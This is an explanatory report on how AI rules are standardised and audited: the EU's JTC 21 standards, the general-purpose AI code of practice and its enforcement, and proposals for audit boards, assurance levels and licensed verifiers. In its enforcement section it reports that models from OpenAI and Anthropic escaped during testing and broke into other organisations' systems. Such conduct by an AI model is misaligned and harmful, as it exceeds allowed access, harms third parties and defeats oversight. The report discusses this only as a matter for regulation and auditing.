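Standards that deal more directly with AI systems are taking longer. In late 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the risk management standard was expected to go to public enquiry soon after the quality management standard. The standards on logging (automatically recording what a system does) and cybersecurity were still drafts in July 2026, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entries *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

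Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to a tight timetable, the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory, and requests for standards on subjects where nobody had established good practice. The third is the hardest to fix, because meeting more often won't help a committee agree on a test that researchers have not yet developed. The Commission also made its first request more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts started work without a final text to implement. It replaced that request with an amended one in 2025.

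A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission ruled unsuitable for the Act, delayed the European work by more than a year. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that large technology companies pushed to use it as the European quality management standard. The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, but an expert on both the European and the international committee told it about the dispute, and the European committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, confirmed that the standard fits the Act badly. Some interviewees suspected companies of deliberately delaying the European work to keep standard-setting at the international level. They offered no direct evidence, and the committee had enough other problems to explain its slowness.

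CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out an exceptional procedure, adopted in October 2025, for the six most delayed drafts. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the drafts, and the working groups would give final comments on each one before the public enquiry. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote and address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

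Several members of JTC 21 warned that this could undermine consensus, according to CMS. The public enquiry lets outsiders object, but under the shortcut a flawed text might gain legal effect before a valid objection changed it. The choice of drafters also favours people whose employers already pay them to attend. CEN and CENELEC still seem to have held a formal approval vote on EN 18286, which iTeh Standards records as closing on June 11, 2026.

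By then the EU was preparing to postpone the law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the main high-risk requirements were due to apply. It delayed them by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI in regulated products. The standards were one reason for the delay, but member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission had supplied neither common specifications nor enough guidance.

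The postponement shows how much power slow drafters can have. The lack of European standards helped delay the legal requirements themselves, whereas auditors in the United States kept working under interim standards while the PCAOB wrote new ones. The delay benefits companies that would have had to meet the requirements, and the benefit can outlast the delay because the Act gives a grace period to systems already on the market. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could apparently stay on sale to private employers after the December deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless its maker significantly changed the design.

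The new dates are fixed, so the requirements should apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing. Companies would then have to interpret the parts of the Act those standards were meant to cover, without the presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product-safety laws, which will add to the work of CEN and CENELEC.

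### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants who pass on what they heard at a meeting must not reveal other people's identities or employers without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people whose profiles mentioned JTC 21 or whom others described as involved. It added a few from sources such as conference biographies.

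The search found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, 13 (9%) from civil society, and 29 from other groups. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

This method is reasonable when there is no official list, but Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every person's membership and could easily miss people who don't advertise their committee work. It saw no reason to think that this biased the results, but consultants, who find clients through sites like LinkedIn, may be keener than civil servants to mention their role.

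The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. With exactly 200 members, companies and consultancies would have held a majority if they employed at least 23 of the 57 people whom the search missed. The Commission accepted that industry was the majority and defended this as normal for highly technical standards.

JTC 21's own survey, begun in March 2025, found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission. This may differ from Corporate Europe Observatory's finding partly because the two classed consultants differently. Companies alone account for only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so both findings could be right if JTC 21 counted most consultants as independent. But the survey results are on an internal platform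 that requires a login, and the Commission's summary doesn't say how many members responded.

Consultants are difficult to classify because they do not have to declare publicly who pays them. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office. Where they have offices, the companies join the national committees directly, as they do for ISO and IEC. One anonymous expert recalled an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who all turned out to have the same line manager.

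In the few countries that publish the membership of their national AI committee, more than half the members come from industry. Civil society has 4% of the members in France and two of the 89 in Britain, whose national body still takes part in CEN and CENELEC. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, though they must present their national committee's agreed position. In February 2024 JTC 21 held a full meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission pointed out that the host national body chooses the venue and that the next meeting took place at a university.

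Membership lists probably understate the influence of the most active participants. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the standards. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, which others then have to argue against.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, this evidence shows an opportunity for capture more than capture itself. In the best-documented dispute, over ISO/IEC 42001, the technology companies didn't get what they wanted. The committee also disputed the international definition of risk, which one expert said would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. Other experts and the Commission's officials, seven of whom observe JTC 21 without a vote, were able to resist. The EU had also tried to limit foreign influence from the start, reportedly leaving out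 ETSI, a third European standards organisation, because American and Chinese companies were too strong there.

### Paying for other voices

EU law requires European standards organisations to involve groups outside big business, and the EU funds four organisations to represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small companies (SBS). They can't vote, but their other rights, which CEN-CENELEC (2026) describes, are fairly strong. They can observe any technical committee and send experts to any working group, where they have the same rights as everyone else. They can comment at the enquiry and the formal vote and, unlike other participants, can also submit formal opinions on drafts.

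The Commission's yearly grants to these organisations average €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. This money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery, so much less is available for AI. Other grants help individual experts and recruit people from universities, civil society and small companies. Experts typically pay their own travel costs. One from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents.

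The money has bought some influence. SBS leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. ETUC leads a task group that tries to widen participation and publishes a newsletter about the committee's work. The Commission says JTC 21 has clearly more civil society experts than committees working on other safety laws. ECOS, however, mostly just monitors the AI work.

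These arrangements give civil society a better position than it has in SC 42, where the EU-funded groups have no automatic right to take part. Many of the corporate experts sit on both committees, so when the European committee leaves an issue to the international one, they can follow it there. A group that can afford only one set of meetings may drop out of the discussion.

### Fundamental rights in private hands

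A more basic objection is that even a perfectly balanced committee would be making judgements about fairness, which people would normally expect a parliament or a court to make. The EU has used harmonised standards since the 1980s for technical matters that engineers can measure, such as how easily a toy catches fire. Researchers quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory say the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. One such judgement is how much more often a hiring program may wrongly reject women than men.

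*Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies under the Act, describes a dilemma: a standards body can settle such questions itself, which it arguably lacks the authority to do, or seek consensus among groups whose interests conflict. Experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias, so consensus may be impossible. An easy way to avoid the dilemma is to standardise the procedure and leave the outcome open. Hallensleben acknowledged that this makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

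Supporters of the system can reply that elected institutions keep the final say, since the Commission may reject a standard and Parliament and member states may object to one. Delegation is also practical, as Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a critic, partly accepts, because a law that contained every technical detail would be even more complicated. But if the drafters leave a threshold out of a standard, politicians have no threshold to object to, and the Commission can set a number only through common specifications.

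The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. It argued that those rules would exclude companies that sell AI systems and that the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to ban those companies' employees, but a weaker reason to keep experts' employers secret, because experts could disclose whom they work for and still take part. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. It also told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows officials which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs that person.

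### Who may read the standards

That business model includes selling the texts. Germany's national body, DIN (2026), charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286 while it was open for comment. The price is negligible for a large company, but it might deter a job applicant who suspects that a program treated them unfairly and wants to learn what its maker was supposed to do.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards on toy safety (*Public.Resource.Org v Commission*). Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies, and the Commission had refused. The court reasoned that people must have free access to the law, and it had already held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects.

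The Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but considers that a standard becomes part of that law only when the Official Journal cites it. By that reasoning, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 only on October 14, 2026, when comments could no longer change the text. CEN and CENELEC still restrict copying of their standards in principle, subject to the ruling. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, recommends easier public access.

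The ruling also did not settle whether the public may see minutes, agendas or participant lists, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out. The Commission has argued that publishing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. A reader of EN 18286 can therefore see what it requires but not who asked for or opposed each requirement. NIST, by contrast, published online the comments it received on its AI framework.

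Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed their work meaningfully before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so, which the Commission is not obliged to follow.

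## The EU code of practice: independent experts appointed by a public authority

For the general-purpose models behind chatbots, the EU chose a quicker route than harmonised standards. The AI Act calls for a code of practice to help developers meet its rules on these models. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those rules, appointed outside experts to write it. The Commission reported in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that there were 13 experts and that more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties contributed.

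The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but the Act's rules bind every developer that sells general-purpose models in the EU, so a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Following the code gives a company weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

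### Who held the pen

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and others to take part. The AI Office then chose chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups from the independent experts who had responded. Participants could comment on drafts but had no vote. The chairs decided which comments to accept. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives later confirmed that the code was adequate.

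Nine of the 13 experts wrote the safety chapter, and their names are on its cover. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Marta Ziosi, co-author of the study of international AI standards by Roberts and Ziosi. An outsider can therefore look up the drafters' careers and ties, which is impossible for most members of JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards. The nine describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Their appointments were temporary, which kept them from becoming dependent on the job. But temporary drafters may hope that a developer will hire them or fund their research afterwards.

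The Commission also hired consultancies to support the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported in June that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at these firms. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded to their concerns. The complaint was about the consultancies, not the chairs, but support staff can matter too, as at the PCAOB, where staff rather than board members leaked the inspection plans.

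### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed the experts in September 2024. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates their three drafts to November, December and March, and the final version to July 10, 2025. The final version came about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

Nine months is very fast for a text of this scope. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took 21 months and ISO/IEC 42001 took nearly 40, and both mostly cover management processes. The chairs saved time because they didn't need 75% of countries to agree.

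Participants had little time to read the drafts, which was hardest on small groups. The chairs released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in mid-November and asked for written comments by November 28. Comments on the second were due on January 15, after the Christmas holidays, and participants had less than three weeks for the third.

### How two requirements changed

The requirement for outside testing ended up close to what one of its advocates had asked for. During the last round of drafting, the think tank interface recommended requiring third-party assessment by default and exempting developers only if they could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search. Under the final chapter, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before its release. If they can't find any despite an early search, they may proceed without them, but must account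 for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks.

The chairs adopted only part of the proposal. They added an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. This spares developers from repeating tests on minor variants, though developers make the comparison themselves. interface also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, but the chapter instead lists qualifications, such as expertise in the risk concerned and experience evaluating models.

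The list of risks that every developer must assess narrowed. In November 2024 it included large-scale discrimination, but by March 2025 the chairs had moved discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights to a second list, of risks that developers might consider. The final chapter requires every developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It is stricter than the March draft in also requiring developers to consider threats to fundamental rights, public health and society when they look for further risks, but developers decide for themselves whether any of those threats is systemic.

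Developers had been pressing for a narrower code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobbying paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The timing fits a lobbying explanation, but there is also a legal one. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a simple program can discriminate as badly as an advanced one.

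### Complaints from both sides

An April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, based on interviews and lobbying papers, concluded that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and weakened the rules, Euronews reported. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

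A more serious charge concerned the last months, when the chairs were turning the third draft into the final text. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* objected that leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, members of the European Parliament similarly asked how the Commission could defend the process when most developers had reportedly received the full final draft and Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes.

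The European Commission justified the separate workshops by pointing out that developers are the code's "main addressees". That is a good reason to ask developers whether a requirement is workable, but a weaker reason to show them a text that others can't see, because nobody else can then object to a change made at their request. The chairs said they had drawn on feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

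Unequal access does not establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The chairs narrowed the list of risks, as developers wanted, but they also adopted a testing requirement that developers had reason to dislike. The public record doesn't show which changes the chairs made because a company asked for them.

Some companies thought the code was still too strict. Meta refused to sign. IAPP reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the final version too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. The US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it presumably objected to the rules on transparency or copyright.

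The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are all the members of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta. Meta is not on the list, though it signed the less demanding White House accord in 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are also absent.

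### What an auditor could check

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer to write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each of the four named dangers, the framework must set out measurable tiers of risk that refer to what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer describes the safeguards each tier calls for, explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria.

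The developer therefore still sets the pass mark, and the chapter contains no figure that an auditor could use to judge whether blocking 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests is enough. But unlike the White House accord, the code constrains how the developer reaches its verdict. The tests must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves in real use, so a developer could not easily justify raising its score by filling the test with 900 crude requests. The developer must also test whether the safeguard withstands people trying to get around it. Before release, it normally has to send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. A developer will probably set a stricter threshold if it has to defend that threshold to a regulator than if only its own board will see it.

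Much of the chapter depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which two auditors could easily read differently. It defines "best practice" as whatever developers of the most advanced models accept as best, so the companies collectively control that benchmark. In many places, though, the standard is the "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. This reduces technical lag, because a better test can become the expected one without anyone amending the code, but an auditor must first decide what the state of the art is.

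The rules on outside evaluators are more precise. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This could exclude a firm that gets most of its income from one developer, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test requests without their permission. This makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the next test, as KPMG did when it used lists of upcoming inspections.

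After release, developers must normally give some independent evaluators free access to the model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish unwelcome findings, and can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Developers themselves have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

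Testing a model is also different from auditing the company that made it. The chapter requires outside testing in most cases, but outside assurance of the company's risk management only "as appropriate". The developer reviews its own framework, and its compliance with that framework, at least once a year. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) tries to clarify who inside a company should be responsible for risk and assurance, and includes a detailed checklist. An auditor could use such a checklist to see whether someone independent of the product teams oversees the risks, but not to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

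### The first months of enforcement

For the code's first year, the European Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

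The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office expected developers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. Mätzler's firm represents developers in these dealings and so has seen the requests. If the account is right, the chapters have become a benchmark even for companies like Meta that rejected them. The code remains legally voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to explain what it did instead.

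In October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. In November the Office asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

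Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the models escaped during testing. The code's text goes further, since signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act, so if the research exemption applies, a developer could break that promise without being fined.

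An open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, identified another weakness, that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office's capacity is small, with 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit alone.

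### Who will revise it

The chairs made that recommendation in a statement published with the final chapter, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also proposed reviewing the code regularly, such as every two years, with input from independent experts and others. A two-year schedule would put the first review in mid-2027. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance and, in very rare cases, could make emergency changes with immediate effect. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, and their developers have since released far more capable ones.

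Until then, much depends on how the AI Office interprets the existing text. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the Office, to help apply the code consistently. Developers and officials could use it to decide what "appropriate" means in practice, without input from the thousand participants who commented on the drafts.

The number of companies that the safety chapter covers may also change without any revision. The chairs wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the rules to the most advanced models. Otherwise, the AI Office's small staff would have to check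 many more companies than the chapter was designed for.

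## Proposals for an independent AI audit standards board or licensed private verifiers

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice had temporary appointments, so none of them is responsible for revising it as models improve. Some researchers want a permanent board to keep AI audit standards up to date. Others want governments to license private verifiers, which would compete to find the best ways to check AI systems. California enacted a law on private verifiers in September 2026, but no government yet has either arrangement working at scale.

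### A board that never finishes its standards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that creating fixed standards for AI audits is "not just insufficient, but actively harmful". Fixed standards are insufficient because AI systems change too fast. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and an image generator.

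Other people's inventions can also make an unchanged model more dangerous. In early 2023, the program AutoGPT began running several copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this, because the auditors considered only how people were using the model at the time. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are still evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

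The claim of active harm rests on several arguments. One is that companies treat a limit as a target. If a safeguard must block 95% of dangerous requests, and every further improvement costs money, a developer has a reason to stop at 95%. Another argument is that once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises the model's score without making the model safer. Manheim and colleagues also complain that standards multiply and conflict, and that nobody has the authority to retire obsolete ones.

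The limit still does some good, because a developer that would have stopped at 90% without the rule now has to reach 95%. This weakens the argument about limits. Leakage is a better reason for a permanent body, which could keep writing new questions and hold some of them back.

The proposed board would issue guidance as problems arise. Manheim and colleagues compare this with FASB, which answers new accounting questions, and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which writes letters explaining how its rules apply to unusual cases. The board would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and add some minimum rules. Working groups would handle risky uses such as medicine and law enforcement.

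The proposal borrows from several industries:

- In aviation, auditors ask employees how seriously their company takes safety. An AI auditor could survey a developer's staff in the same way.
- In nuclear power, regulators oversee the design process and the culture of the organisation, since nobody can tell from a finished plant alone whether it is safe. Manheim and colleagues want AI audits to start with data collection and continue after release.
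- In accounting, outside auditors see a company's confidential records without publishing them. They also report serious misstatements instead of just asking the company to correct them. An AI auditor would likewise report a dangerous flaw even if the developer fixed it before release.

It is less clear whether the board would write audit criteria. Manheim and colleagues say that an audit should establish facts and that regulators and lawmakers should decide what to require. An auditor who finds that a company owes more than it owns, for example, has still completed the audit. Similarly, if a safeguard blocked 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests, the auditor would report the result and lawmakers would decide whether it was good enough. But Manheim and colleagues also say that when new dangers appear, standard-setters should define tests that models must pass. That would let the board decide what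 to require, a decision they otherwise leave to regulators and lawmakers.

Manheim and colleagues do not say exactly who would sit on the board. They want regulators, developers, auditors, ethicists and the public to take part, including people whom algorithms have harmed. But their conclusion describes a board of "people actively building auditing systems and performing audits", with regulators and industry cooperating. That sounds close to the arrangement Congress ended in 2002, in which auditors wrote the rules for their own work. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent capture, though they expect open proceedings to make its progress easier to judge.

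Proposals for an AI audit standards board also assume that a permanent board would revise its standards quickly, but the PCAOB often failed to do this and left decades-old interim standards in place. A permanent AI board would also need deadlines and enough staff.

### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues describe in more detail what auditors would do. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates, and for the top two levels' dates they assume that large investments begin soon.

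| Level | Length of the audit | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

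At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system from the outside and sees a limited number of internal documents. An audit at this level can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in ordinary tests, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so the audit can't detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit in some other fields.

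At AAL-2, the auditor also interviews staff, tests the model without its safeguards, and repeats some of the company's own tests. The auditor also checks that the model under test is the one customers use. These steps can expose sloppy work and test results the company picked because they looked good. They can still miss a secret training run, or problems in parts of the company the auditor didn't sample.

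An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does. The auditor has full access to the models and training data, monitors the company continuously and may examine any decision. Someone other than the developer must fund the audit. An audit of this kind should catch most concealment, but a company could still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is trying hard to cheat. Several teams work independently, inspect buildings at short notice and take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control verification, and suggest that an AI safety agreement between the United States and China might need audits like these.

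They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Customers could then use the levels to tell a three-week test from a thorough investigation. The White House accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" does not make that distinction.

However, the levels measure confidence in the findings, and Brundage and colleagues treat the criteria separately. An AAL-1 auditor might report that a safeguard blocked 97% of dangerous requests in a test. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost certain that the tested safeguard was the one in use and that the company had hidden nothing, but neither auditor could say whether blocking 97% was enough.

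### Who would audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also set out rules to protect auditors' independence. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. Audit firms should keep their consulting work separate from their auditing. Someone who has recently left a developer could advise on a narrow technical question but should not lead the audit.

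An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the warning threshold for fees from a single client is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual total. A firm that only audited frontier developers and earned equal fees from each would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that firms may need other work.

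Brundage and colleagues are more worried about developers choosing and paying their own auditors, and want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers could pay the auditors, or the whole industry could pay a levy into a fund run by a regulator or another independent body. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well either works. Meanwhile, the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors themselves.

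Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, to write standards for auditors. It would inspect auditors' work and could take away their accreditation. A government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board, which would be a better safeguard than a board mainly of working auditors.

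Several governments could each have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the board. This would help its standards gain acceptance abroad. But it would also let each government punish a member whose vote it disliked, unless the rules allowed removal only for misconduct.

Brundage and colleagues are much less definite about audit criteria. They say that developing the criteria is a task for companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies, and point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety requirements. They mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private organisations find ways to stay below it, but do not recommend a particular approach.

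### AVERI

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes these ideas. Fortune (2026) reported its launch on January 15, 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI is not an audit firm, but it planned pilot projects with companies to show how such audits could work.

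AVERI also helps write standards. It was a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of eight organisations set up in December 2025, and some of its staff helped write the Forum's first standard, AEF-1. That standard covers matters such as evaluators' financial ties, access to systems and freedom to publish. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding "gold standard". AVERI now has a director of standards, Patricia Paskov, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*.

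Brundage wants the gold standard to cover questions such as when a developer should tell auditors about its training process and whether auditors should use company laptops to keep the information secure. The answers would belong in an assurance standard because they concern how to audit, not how safe a developer's model has to be.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, The Decoder reports. Brundage lists donors including the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, AIUC, Fathom, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

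Some of these donors have an interest in the result. AIUC sells certificates and insurance, so it would gain if more customers demanded audits, and Fathom campaigns for private verifiers. Employees of both helped write the January paper. Such ties are normal for a think tank, and Brundage discloses them. But a body with power over auditors would need stricter rules. Congress, for example, lets PCAOB members take almost no money from the firms they oversee.

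AVERI has no such power. Brundage says it will put "soft pressure" on auditors to improve, which a developer or an auditor can ignore.

### Regulatory markets

Private verifiers would have more power if the law required developers to use one. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who advises AVERI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation with this requirement. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves are not accountable to the public.

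The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and private firms would develop ways of achieving them and apply for licences. Every developer would have to hire a licensed firm and follow its requirements. The firms would compete for clients, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

Suppose the government decides that safeguards must block 99% of dangerous requests. One verifier might pay experts to find new ways to disguise such requests, while another might build an AI system that does it faster. If the automated tests worked equally well and cost less, developers would switch to them, and no official would have to rewrite a rule. This could reduce how far testing methods lag behind the technology, though the government would still have to keep the target up to date.

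A verifier in this system does more than an ordinary auditor, because it writes part of the standard it enforces, namely the tests for the target that the public authority sets. The choice of test can matter as much as the target, as the example of crude and disguised requests showed.

### SB 813 and other state laws

California's SB 813 began as a bold version of this idea and changed several times. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm their AI caused if a private organisation designated by the state's attorney general had certified the AI. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but it might have left injured people with nobody to sue.

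By May 1 the immunity had become a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025). In January 2026 the bill changed again to create a state commission on AI standards and safety. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an advocate of private verifiers, as the source of the bill authorising them.

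In a version described in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, the commission would have written both a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for verifiers to use. The law California finally enacted sets criteria for designating verifiers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

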